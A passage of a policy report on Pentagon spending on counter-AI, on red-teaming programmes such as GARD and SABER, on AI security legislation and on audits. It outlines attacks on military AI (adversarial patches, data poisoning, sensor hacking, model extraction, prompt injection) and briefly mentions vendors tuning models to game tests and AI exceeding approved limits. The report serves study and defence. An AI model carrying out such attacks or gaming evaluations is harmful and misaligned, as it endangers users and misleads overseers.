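The larger line's fall from $57.7 million in 2025 to a requested $29.7 million in 2026 is also misleading. Forecast International attributed it to the Army moving work into an electronic warfare research programme. The receiving project is listed at $57.9 million, about twice the $28.0 million that left the alliances, so some of its money must come from elsewhere.

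### Working out the ratio

Fiscal 2024 is the best year to use because GARD and both Army lines have figures for it. A narrow count includes only GARD, at $10.0 million. Adding the cyber alliance brings the total to $15.5 million, and adding the Army's other alliances brings it to $73.6 million. This broad count treats the two Army lines as separate because they have different project codes. If they overlap, the total falls to $68.1 million.

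The table divides these counts by two pairs of totals from the previous section. For 2021, the Pentagon requested $0.8 billion for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. For 2027, it requested $9.1 billion to build AI into military systems and run two AI-assisted command networks, and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Neither pair is for 2024, but spending grew so much between 2021 and 2027 that the right total for 2024 probably lies between them.

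| Counter-AI count (fiscal 2024) | AI alone, 2021 ($0.8 billion) | AI plus autonomy, 2021 ($2.5 billion) | AI alone, 2027 ($9.1 billion) | AI plus autonomy, 2027 ($63.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: $10.0 million | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.11% | 0.016% |
| Middle: $15.5 million | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.17% | 0.024% |
| Broad: $73.6 million | 9.2% | 2.9% | 0.81% | 0.12% |

The highest percentage is almost 600 times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the choice of total, which changes the result about 80-fold, while the choice of counter-AI count changes it about sevenfold. Adding autonomy spending to the total lowers every percentage, although many of the machines that money pays for contain no AI that an enemy could fool. The combined totals may also count some work twice. Konaev and colleagues asked the Pentagon to publish the overlap between its AI and autonomy research, which would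 help correct any double counting.

The most reasonable of the published comparisons divides the middle count by AI spending alone, which gives a range of 0.17 to 1.9 percent. It includes work that is at least partly about protecting AI and leaves out general research alliances and remotely piloted drones. The similarity to Matheny's figure is largely a coincidence, because he was estimating a share of all AI research, while the table compares mostly military research with military use.

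Comparing research spending only with other research spending removes one source of distortion. The three counts equal 0.5, 0.7 and 3.3 percent of the $2.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI research in 2027, though the years still do not match. GARD equals about $1 in every $5,850 of the full $58.5 billion AI request, but most of that request is for data centres to be built over several years.

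Which total to use also depends on what Congress does. The Sovereign AI Infrastructure line had no funding in 2025 or 2026, and all of the $4.2 billion requested for it in 2027 depends on a reconciliation bill, according to the news site Defence Blog. That request is 57 times the broad counter-AI count. Without any reconciliation money, the whole AI request would fall to $12.5 billion or less, and every share calculated from it would rise.

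A deliberately high estimate of counter-AI spending would include all of DARPA's Advanced Enabling Technologies element, the operational testing account and the Army alliance money in the 2026 request, plus the CDAO's whole 2023 appropriation. The total would be about $1.1 billion, or 12 percent of the $9.1 billion for AI in 2027. Most of the $1.1 billion has nothing to do with attacks on AI, so the true share from these sources must be much lower. But 12 percent is not a firm upper limit, because it leaves out secret programmes and protection that suppliers include in the price of their products.

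### What secrecy and mixed budgets hide

None of the sums in the budget table is clearly for attacking an enemy's AI, the part of counter-AI most likely to be secret. The public budget contains lines labelled only as classified programmes, and the intelligence agencies publish little beyond overall totals. The classified programmes or the intelligence agencies could therefore be funding counter-AI without any public record of it.

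One secret item in the 2027 request, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", is large enough to change the comparison. The name suggests using AI to deter an enemy, which is not counter-AI. But if just a tenth of the money were for defeating enemy AI, that $240 million would be more than three times the broad count. No public evidence supports or rules out such a share.

Unclassified spending can be just as hard to identify. The request includes $6.8 billion for building AI into weapons, sensors and office work. If suppliers spent 1 percent of that on protecting their models from attack, the $68 million would nearly double the broad count without adding a budget line. Some of the $46.0 billion for computing infrastructure would also protect models from theft, but secure buildings are ordinary protection for any valuable computer, so they don't count as counter-AI here.

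The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence used "AI assurance" to mean protecting AI and "counter-AI" to mean attacking it, so a budget search for "counter-AI" alone could miss spending on protection.

Only the part of drone defence designed to deceive or disable a drone's AI belongs in the counter-AI count, because guns and interceptors destroy a drone whether a person or a learned model is flying it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon's Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D* reports that the task force requested $580.3 million for research and development in 2027, a total that does not list that part separately. The request is nearly eight times the broad counter-AI count. The full 2027 request for defences against drones is $20.6 billion, more than twice the $9.1 billion for putting AI into use. Counting all of it as counter-AI would make the Pentagon appear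 to spend more on defeating AI than on fielding it.

Both counter-AI spending and AI spending are partly hidden. The Pentagon has secret AI programmes, and some ordinary weapons contain AI that isn't named in any budget title. Counting all the hidden AI money would lower the percentages in the table, offsetting at least some of the increase from counting all the hidden counter-AI money.

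## How close are counter-AI programmes to use in the field?

The Pentagon's public counter-AI work has produced test tools, datasets and pilot exercises, but there is no public evidence that operational units routinely use any of it. Most of it is at the prototype stage, step two of the five-step scale. Since December 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon by law to write a security policy for its AI. Meanwhile, the Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil, which both need protection, are already in use.

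| Effort | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GARD, DARPA's programme against deception | 2 | Outsiders can run its tools, and the CDAO took some of them over |
| SABER, DARPA's battlefield red team | 1, moving towards 2 | Contracts and planned exercises, but no published results |
| The CDAO's testing tools | 2 | Working software, with no sign that programmes must use it |
| The CDAO's red-teaming pilots | 2 | Trial exercises and a planned handbook |
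| MYSTIC DEPOT, a shared testing system | 3, without a product | A request to industry in March 2026 |
| Security policy for military AI | 3 | A legal duty under the 2026 defence act |
| Maven Smart System | Probably 4 | Operational use and a large funding request |
| GenAI.mil | Wide use, but 4 and 5 not shown | Commercial models on a Pentagon platform |

### GARD's tools and their new owner

DARPA started GARD because the defences of the time usually worked only against particular attacks. A classifier trained to resist one deceptive pattern could still fail against another. The agency wanted defences that worked against broad categories of attack. It also wanted to test them in realistic scenarios, because the simple scores researchers used often had little to do with security.

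Researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built a set of public tools for this work, which DARPA released (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Armory, a virtual test platform, runs repeatable attacks against a defence so that teams can compare results. It takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the free library that Bastian demonstrated in 2022, and its scenarios from MITRE. A separate dataset focuses on real-world examples of adversarial patches, patterns that an attacker places in a scene to mislead a model. The researchers also published training materials.

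Most of these tools measure how well a model is protected. The toolbox includes defences, but a team that runs Armory mainly learns how badly its classifier fails and then has to retrain or replace it.

DARPA planned to pass GARD's work to other parts of the Pentagon during fiscal 2024. In March 2024, DefenseScoop quoted Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, as saying that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the CDAO had received some of its tools. The CDAO's slides from February 2024, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, partly confirm the handover, since they list both Armory and the toolbox among the software for testing AI. They do not show what became of the defences that Turek praised.

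The CDAO has also adapted the toolbox for military needs such as drones and surveillance. According to the workshop page *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, it worked with IBM on this "hardened extension" through a project called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC is meant to supply the whole Pentagon with compatible software for testing models. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the Pentagon's testing was fragmented because programmes kept building their own tools, with little assurance that these were mature or would work together. Kitware, a software company, develops some of JATIC's tools, so it benefits from this assessment.

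Neither the slides nor Kitware's account shows how many programme offices use these tools, or that any office is required to use them, so the tools stay at step two.

### SABER's red team

Researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in simulations or in much tidier conditions than a battlefield, so DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The programme is meant to form a red team that attacks military AI in the field, and to give the Pentagon a method it can keep using. The targets are self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years.

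*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains to bidders how DARPA's exercises work. Some contractors devise the attacks and one combines them into a toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit to attack a vehicle or drone operated by a separate Blue Team. Each exercise lasts at least seven days. The attackers may hack a camera to corrupt its images, put a printed patch in the vehicle's path, or poison data that the Blue Team might later use for retraining. Their knowledge of the target ranges from full access to the "hidden box" that Bastian described in 2022.

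The red team may use hacking or electronic warfare to reach the system, but an attack counts only if it damages the system's AI components. This rule is close to the narrow definition of counter-AI used in this report. The team also has to consider several sensors at once, because a vehicle with both cameras and lidar (a laser range-finder) may still drive safely when only its cameras are fooled. DARPA will judge the team by how much it degrades both the machine and the decisions of the person supervising it.

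Bastian, who manages the programme, thinks earlier work concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places where an enemy could interfere, including the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and links between components. DARPA quotes him as saying that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods to do real harm. A laboratory test of one attack on one model can't show this, so the field exercises would add something new even if they used only known techniques.

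SABER's scope is narrow, however. Asked about defence, DARPA replied that the programme "is not interested in defense". The red team will give the Blue Team feedback, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme. Even if SABER succeeds, the weaknesses it finds may therefore remain unless someone else pays to fix them. SABER also excludes large language models and cyberattacks on command posts, so it does not cover GenAI.mil and very likely does not cover Maven.

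The contracts are small. SAM Daily lists BAE Systems' award at $3.9 million, and BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists one to Lockheed Martin for $4.7 million on the same day. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. HigherGov records 51 bids under DARPA's solicitation.

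SIGNAL Media's article gives a two-year schedule: four months of planning, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, a similar stage against drones, and a short closing phase. If the schedule began with the awards on 1 February 2026, the ground-vehicle stage would run until about the end of February 2027 and the drone stage until about November 2027. This timing fits the end date of BAE's contract, 31 January 2028.

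No published SABER results could be found as of early December 2026. That would be expected even if the programme had produced some, because it is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The combined toolkit may already work, but the public evidence shows only that the attack techniques exist as research.

DARPA's own driving software was ready before the first known SABER contracts. A bidder's question in the FAQ names RACER, an off-road autonomy programme, as the source of the ground vehicle. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that on 14 January 2026, 18 days before those contracts, DARPA confirmed the software was ready to pass to military units and commercial users. According to DARPA, RACER had by then been through eight experiments and led to several new companies. Software that is ready to pass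 on may not yet be in the field, so the Army could still act on the red team's findings, but it would have to wait for them or repair vehicles it had already bought.

### The CDAO's pilots

The CDAO's red-teaming has dealt with language models. In its best-documented exercise, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system tested three well-known models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The CDAO ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. The volunteers wrote prompts based on fictional patients, and the organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

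That is an average of about four findings per participant, but it is weak evidence about vulnerability to enemy attack. The Pentagon did not publish how many findings concerned security, how many it confirmed, or how serious they were. The only kind of problem its spokesperson described was demographic bias. A chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups of patients has a serious reliability problem, but hardening it against attack would not fix that. The participants were medical staff, who could recognize bad advice but had no particular training in prompt injection.

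An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered participants a financial bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The CDAO planned to turn the medical pilot's results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run their own exercises. If they do, the pilots may matter more for spreading the method than for their findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the CDAO to have red teams attack AI before deployment. The pilots will remain at step two until someone makes such exercises a regular duty.

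A newer project could do that for many programmes at once. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes software that would run the same tests on any supplier's AI, on both classified and unclassified networks. It would automatically send models hostile prompts, imitate damaged or jammed networks, and monitor models over time. The request also includes "gaming resistance", so that suppliers can't tune a model to pass the test.

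Most of this is ordinary evaluation, and red-teaming is one feature among many. Companies had until 24 March to respond. It is unclear whether the government has since chosen a supplier, so this report counts MYSTIC DEPOT as a stated requirement without a product.

### Two systems already in use

GenAI.mil shows how quickly the Pentagon can move when it buys a finished product. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, and soon afterwards announced plans for GenAI.mil (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their models on the department's classified networks. The maximum value of one 2025 contract is almost 16 times the combined value of the three known SABER awards.

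The platform is hard to place on the scale because there is no clear evidence of either the multi-year funding of step four or the training and testing of step five. Step four is a fair estimate for Maven, because commands use it in operations and the Pentagon has asked for money to extend it.

Both systems are much further into use than any public effort to protect AI. The comparison is a little unfair to the protective tools, since a red team needs far fewer users than an office assistant, and a handful of skilled testers could in principle serve the whole department. Regular work on the systems that troops use would put the protective tools at step five, but there is no public record of these programmes doing such work.

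### What American law requires

The U.S. defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders the secretary of defense to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, or by 16 June 2026. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides harmful code in the file that stores a model. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring, and requirements for training staff.

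The same section ordered a review of how well the Pentagon's existing practices work, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report has to identify gaps in protection and any further money or legal powers the department needs. It could become the best single source on the state of hardening. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish the report, so the committees may have it even though it is not public.

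U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The defence secretary must then write these standards into the rules for defence contracts. The strictest requirements are to protect the most capable systems about as well as the government protects its national security systems. Contract rules could be more effective than a general policy because a contractor that breaks them can lose business.

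However, Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. It set no date for finishing the framework and asked only for a progress update within 180 days. It is also unclear whether that update arrived.

Neither section names evasion, which means fooling a model with deceptive inputs such as a pattern painted on a tank. Section 1512 lists seven threats, and section 1513 mentions data poisoning, theft and "adversarial tampering". The lists are not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could include evasion in its policy, but the wording fits language models and stolen software better than it fits a target classifier. The Congressional Research Service's summary places data poisoning under section 1512, but the enacted text has it only in section 1513.

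U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) also gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to add AI-related security problems to the cybersecurity training of troops and civilian staff. This would meet part of step five if the training covered attacks on the systems trainees use.

These duties may meet less resistance than the January strategy's emphasis on speed suggests. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree on AI cybersecurity. Lawfare notes that Hegseth included secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

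Later proposals focus on finding out when something has gone wrong. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in section 1501 of its draft of the 2027 defence act. Brown, Joe and colleagues, of the law firm Wiley, explain the draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, leaving its approved limits or performing much worse than it should. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report problems in good faith with some protection against punishment. The lawyers note that no federal programme yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

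Such a programme could count attacks that no common record now covers, but only those that someone notices. An analyst who accepts a false mark on a dummy gun, for example, would not report it. The draft also contained a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models. The House Armed Services Committee lists the framework as section 1512, which is also the number of the AI security policy in the 2026 act. The same subcommittee therefore wanted both faster delivery and better reporting of failures.

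Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, comes closest to requiring a test attack on an AI system before troops rely on it. The bill covers "high-consequence" uses, which include recommending targets for lethal operations, so it would probably apply to Maven. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic tests, "including adversarial conditions where feasible", and had prepared fallback procedures in case an enemy compromised the system.

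The words "where feasible" weaken the requirement considerably. An official could approve a system without an attack test by finding that no suitable red team was available, and given the state of SABER and the pilots, that might often be true.

Gillibrand and Jim Banks followed in October with the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, aimed at companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days of recognizing that they are serious. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their security information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn more about the suppliers GenAI.mil depends on, but it would hear about thefts too late to prevent them.

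| Measure | What it orders | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 1512 | A policy, a review and a report | Law since December 2025 |
| 2026 defence act, section 1513 | A policy that leads to binding contract rules | Law since December 2025 |
| House draft for 2027, section 1501 | A reporting system | Proposed in May 2026; later fate unclear |
| Gillibrand bill, June 2026 | Tests and written approval before use, which would require a testing capability | Introduced and sent to committee; later fate unclear |
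| Banks–Gillibrand bill, October 2026 | Reporting rules for large suppliers | Proposed |

None of the provisions described here sets aside money for protecting AI. Section 1513 comes closest, because its framework must include a plan identifying the resources needed and ways to fund them. Hardening therefore stays at step three until the Pentagon or Congress funds such a plan.

### What is known about attacking an enemy's AI

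Public information about offensive counter-AI work is fragmentary. When a bidder for DARPA's SABER programme asked whether proposals could include ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". SABER's toolkit could therefore give the Pentagon a start on an offensive capability.

DARPA also ruled out techniques classified above Secret, but encouraged bidders to mention their experience with them. It evidently thought that some firms had done relevant work above that level. In its answer, DARPA didn't say whether that work was aimed at AI or only at the radios and computers around it.

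The clearest demand for an offensive programme is Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would require the CDAO to run a classified research programme on countermeasures against enemy AI, from autonomous weapons to command systems. A new group of analysts would search for exploitable weaknesses in those systems and keep a secret database of Chinese military AI programmes. The amendment specifies no funding amount, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

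The amendment is only weak evidence that the Pentagon has no such programme, because Congress sometimes writes existing work into law and most of its members may not know about a secret programme. Public evidence supports placing the offensive half little higher than step one on the scale, but its true position could be anywhere from there to routine use.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has a stated requirement for hardening. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence's principles have required AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and its 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how defence teams must apply those principles. In November 2024 the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.22 million. The directive belongs at step three, and the laboratory's research belongs at step one until it produces something that others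 can try. The laboratory serves national security in general, so its funding isn't directly comparable with that of a military programme such as GARD.

NATO is in a similar position. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to testing the security and robustness of AI applications throughout their life cycle, but members have to do most of that work themselves. The alliance has been quicker to acquire AI, and in 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command. Kunertova's study of attacks on military AI is useful preparation, but it is not a protective programme.

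China's progress is the hardest to judge. CSET's 2021 study of Chinese military AI covered nearly 350 equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. These public contracts show what the PLA was buying, but not whether its units could use it, and they omit secret purchases. They may also list a decoy or jammer meant for use against an American classifier as ordinary equipment. The exercise at Zhurihe is better evidence of practice because troops there rehearsed against AI-assisted targeting, which is part of step five. But one reported exercise and a set of contracts from 2020 are too little evidence to rank China ahead of or behind the United States.

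## What have government auditors found?

Auditors have found poorly protected computers, incomplete lists of AI systems and overdue policies at the Pentagon. None of their public reports on how the Pentagon governs, buys and protects AI describes attacking a military model to see whether it would fail. The one that came closest was *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), from the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, which now also uses the name DoW OIG).

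### The 2020 audit of AI projects

The auditors examined how far the Pentagon had got in setting rules for AI and whether its organizations protected AI data and technology from cyber threats, including those from insiders. To assess that protection, they reviewed six of the 446 AI projects that Pentagon organizations had reported to them. The Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force each ran one. Contractors ran the other two, one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which counters weapons of mass destruction, and one for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which looks for new uses for existing weapons.

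| Missing or weak control | Where the auditors found the problem |
|---|---|
| Strong passwords, or a second proof of identity at login | Marine Corps, Air Force, DTRA contractor |
| Virus scans of every folder | SCO contractor |
| Scans for weaknesses in the network | DTRA contractor |
| Monitoring of what users do | Army, Marine Corps, SCO contractor |
| Automatic locking of idle computers | Air Force, both contractors |
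| Physical security | Army, Marine Corps, Navy, both contractors |

Every project had at least one weakness. At the Marine Corps site, staff needed an electronic card to enter the server room, but the auditors found the master key lying unattended on a desk. The project's chief analyst had told them that the network faced no threats, because it was not connected to the internet and he trusted the people working on it. The Air Force project did not lock idle computers because its data came from public sources and, its administrator said, needed no protection.

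The Air Force's reasoning is sound as far as secrecy is concerned, since nobody needs to steal public data, but an intruder could still corrupt the copy used to train a model. DoD OIG wrote mostly about theft, so its findings apply most directly to extraction, and less directly to poisoning by someone with access to the computers. They don't apply to evasion, because a classifier on a secure server can still mistake a painted tank for a truck.

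The six projects are also too few to represent all 446, and the auditors did not choose them as a statistical sample. An Army general objected that the Army project might not be typical and was not yet handling sensitive data. The Navy denied that its site had broken any rule on physical security.

The director of the Army's AI task force raised the missing subject in his comments on the draft. He pointed out that machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that hackers might reverse-engineer a model to find its weak points or recover parts of its original data. He wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the CDAO's predecessor, to work with NIST on protections that ordinary computer systems do not need. He also asked for an Army regulation to cover "counter AI", a term he used in yet another sense, to mean protecting data that troops unintentionally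 give away to an enemy's AI.

DoD OIG agreed that the services needed guidance, but replied that a security classification guide should address his concerns. Such a guide tells staff which information to keep secret, but it would not make the model harder to fool.

### Later work by inspectors general

The closest later audit, DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), examined Advana, a store of Pentagon data that the CDAO runs. Advana draws on 437 other systems and gives military and civilian staff AI tools for analysing what it holds. The auditors asked whether the CDAO had controls to ensure that data from the 387 non-financial systems arrived complete and accurate. They tested 20 standard controls and looked closely at three of the systems.

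The CDAO had connected 78 of the 387 systems without the required agreement on who was responsible for what. It ran its own checks on incoming data only for financial systems. The access forms for 26 of the 29 people with special privileges over the connections did not justify that level of access. Fourteen of the forms were for contractors whose stated access had expired, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether those contractors had received extensions. CDAO officials explained that they had not thought the standards applied to every system, and that they were short of staff.

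DoW OIG was mainly worried that leaders would make bad decisions from bad data. It also warned that outdated access increased the risk that privileged users would manipulate data. We infer that an insider could poison a model this way if it were trained on the data, although the auditors did not examine any model's training data. The inference is reasonable because Advana had absorbed key parts of the Joint Common Foundation, the Pentagon's shared platform for AI developers, according to officials cited in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

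A careful attacker could still poison the data even if everything on the auditors' list were fixed. The missing checks cover things like an entry's length and format, and whether its value is allowed. They would catch a corrupted file but could miss a poisoned example, because it can meet all these requirements. Controlling who can change the data probably matters more for preventing poisoning.

The CDAO resisted much of the audit. A deputy under secretary, responding for it, said that more than 10,000 users could manage connections to Advana and that there was a practical limit to reviewing them all. The auditors replied that they had asked for a review of only the small group with security privileges. The deputy under secretary also said that the CDAO would in future write agreements only for unusual cases, but the auditors did not accept this either.

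The inspector general has also evaluated Maven, but the results are classified. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) said the evaluation would assess how effectively the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it to the rest of the Pentagon. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* followed in February 2026, and its single recommendation is also classified. The evaluators may have examined protection from attack, although the announcement did not mention it. A planned evaluation with a similar aim will assess whether the National Security Agency is integrating AI into its interception work in line with official guidance, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*.

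USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) is a more direct inspection of AI security, but at a civilian department, the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors found that 73 of the department's 82 identified uses of AI lacked authorization to operate and were missing from its cybersecurity tracking system, ExecutiveGov reported. Two of the nine authorized systems lacked required security documents. This inspection also checked compliance and paperwork, and it did not cover the Pentagon. But the inspectors could count the unauthorized uses because they had a list of 82 to check.

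### Why missing lists and guidance matter

An office needs a list of its AI systems before it can test them for weaknesses, because a red team has to know what exists, who is responsible for it and which model it uses. If attackers find a flaw in a commercial model, the Pentagon also needs the list to find and repair every system that uses that model. Weak inventories are therefore indirect evidence about hardening. They show that the Pentagon would struggle to find out which systems are easy to fool, but not that any particular system is.

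In 2020 the JAIC had no standard definition of AI, and staff disagreed about what qualified, even within one organization. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms, while the project's manager said it was autonomy, not AI. DoD OIG started with an existing Pentagon list of 456 AI projects, found that some had ended, and had to ask the organizations again to reach its count of 446.

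In 2022, GAO examined the Pentagon's AI strategies, its inventory of AI activities and how well its organizations worked together on AI. The auditors reviewed strategies and laws, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. The inventory left out classified activities, which probably include many of the systems an enemy would most want to attack. Officials said later stages of the inventory would fix its gaps. The Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans also did not fully describe the money involved or the risks of adopting AI.

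GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) uses a more recent, classified Pentagon list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The Pentagon was using much more AI by then than in 2019, so the drop from 446 almost certainly reflects a different way of counting. As a result, we can't calculate from the two lists what share of military AI anyone has tested.

In June 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and recommended that the department and the services write some. In December 2023, it found that the Pentagon had not fully defined and identified its AI workforce, and recommended that it assign responsibility for doing so and set a timetable. Neither report was about enemy attack, but buyers without guidance may not know to ask for tests of how well AI withstands attack, and the Pentagon will find it hard to judge whether it has enough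 people to run those tests if it has not identified its AI specialists.

The responsibilities of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) were also unclear. In its 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the office's governance, DoD OIG planned to look at both the CDAO's policies and how it buys and develops AI. The policy work was so far behind that evaluators dropped the question about buying and said they would consider it for a future evaluation. A directive setting out the CDAO's role was due by June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, and officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about what the office was responsible for. If nobody is sure who sets the rules for military AI, it is also hard to say who should order an attack test or pay for repairs.

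### What buyers failed to pass on

For a 2026 report, GAO examined how federal agencies were acquiring AI, what difficulties they faced and whether they were ready to share what they had learned. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth and analysed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the 13 acquisitions were at the Pentagon, and the rest were at the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government.

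None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it, so they were losing lessons about contract terms on testing and data rights. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. A bad contract can make an AI system difficult to harden for years. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then could not require the supplier to test its AI after the award. A military office that did the same might have no right to order an attack test.

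Rights to the technology matter for a similar reason. Officials from NGA's Maven programme told GAO that they had found it difficult to decide which data and intellectual property rights they needed to keep future contracts open to competition. After a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff, they still wanted more training. But if the Pentagon does not have the right to inspect a model, its red team may be limited to a black-box test, while an enemy who steals the weights can prepare a white-box attack.

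Some of the evidence was positive. The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for the service's AI, had a contract for test and evaluation services. GAO also cautioned that its 13 cases do not represent federal purchases in general. An individual programme may test its models thoroughly even if headquarters has no complete list and nobody records the lessons. The indirect evidence that the Pentagon cannot show how well its AI is protected is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how vulnerable that AI is.

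### What became of the recommendations

Inspectors general call a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to an action that would fix the problem, and "closed" once auditors verify the action. So a resolved recommendation can stay open for years.

| Report | What the auditors asked the Pentagon to do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| DoD OIG, AI data and technology (2020) | Set rules for AI and correct the security weaknesses (34 recommendations) | Three open in October 2025 |
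| GAO, strategies and inventory (2022) | Complete its strategies, plan its inventory and define roles (7) | Six closed; one open, with completion expected by April 2027 |
| GAO, acquisition guidance and workforce (2023) | Write guidance for buyers; define and identify AI staff | Not established |
| DoD OIG, the CDAO's policies (2024) | Publish a plan for the AI strategy and finish the policy documents (2) | One closed; the other apparently still open in June 2026 |
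| DoW OIG, Maven (2026) | Classified (1) | Open |
| GAO, AI acquisitions (2026) | Collect lessons learned (1 for the Pentagon) | Pentagon agreed, April 2026 |
| DoW OIG, Advana (2026) | Control connections, access and incoming data (12) | Ten unresolved, two resolved but open, May 2026 |

The three recommendations from 2020 that DoD OIG listed as open concern logins, monitoring of users and the physical security of servers. None needs new research, and the services had had more than five years to carry them out. Their status in 2026 is less certain. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo that opened a review of unfinished work, does not list the 2020 report. The review covers only evaluations and related advisories, and the 2020 report was an audit, so its absence does not mean that the Pentagon has fixed the problems.

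A closed recommendation also doesn't necessarily mean that the Pentagon finished the work it concerned. GAO had asked for a roadmap towards a complete inventory, and closed that recommendation when the Pentagon produced the roadmap, which it could do without completing the inventory. GAO closed another recommendation, on the Joint Common Foundation, after the Pentagon had made a roadmap, abandoned the platform and adopted alternatives.

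The only 2022 recommendation still open is to set out who does what on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but not the directive that was supposed to follow. In August 2025 the Pentagon reorganized the office and told its research and engineering leadership to update the charter. A year later, officials were still coordinating the changes. On 18 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

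### Has anyone audited the two sides together?

None of these auditors compared spending on military AI with spending on protecting it or on defeating an enemy's, and they could not have done so from the records they describe. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's strategies gave incomplete information about funding. In later work on technology spending, it found that the Pentagon's research office did not see all the services' projects.

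Such an audit would need agreed definitions of both AI and counter-AI. That may take some debate, because in 2020 the Pentagon's chief information officer, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, doubted that a single definition of AI was useful. DoD OIG insisted that the department could not account for its investments without one. In 2023 the CDAO issued a list of common terms for AI, which satisfied GAO, but the meaning of counter-AI is still unsettled.

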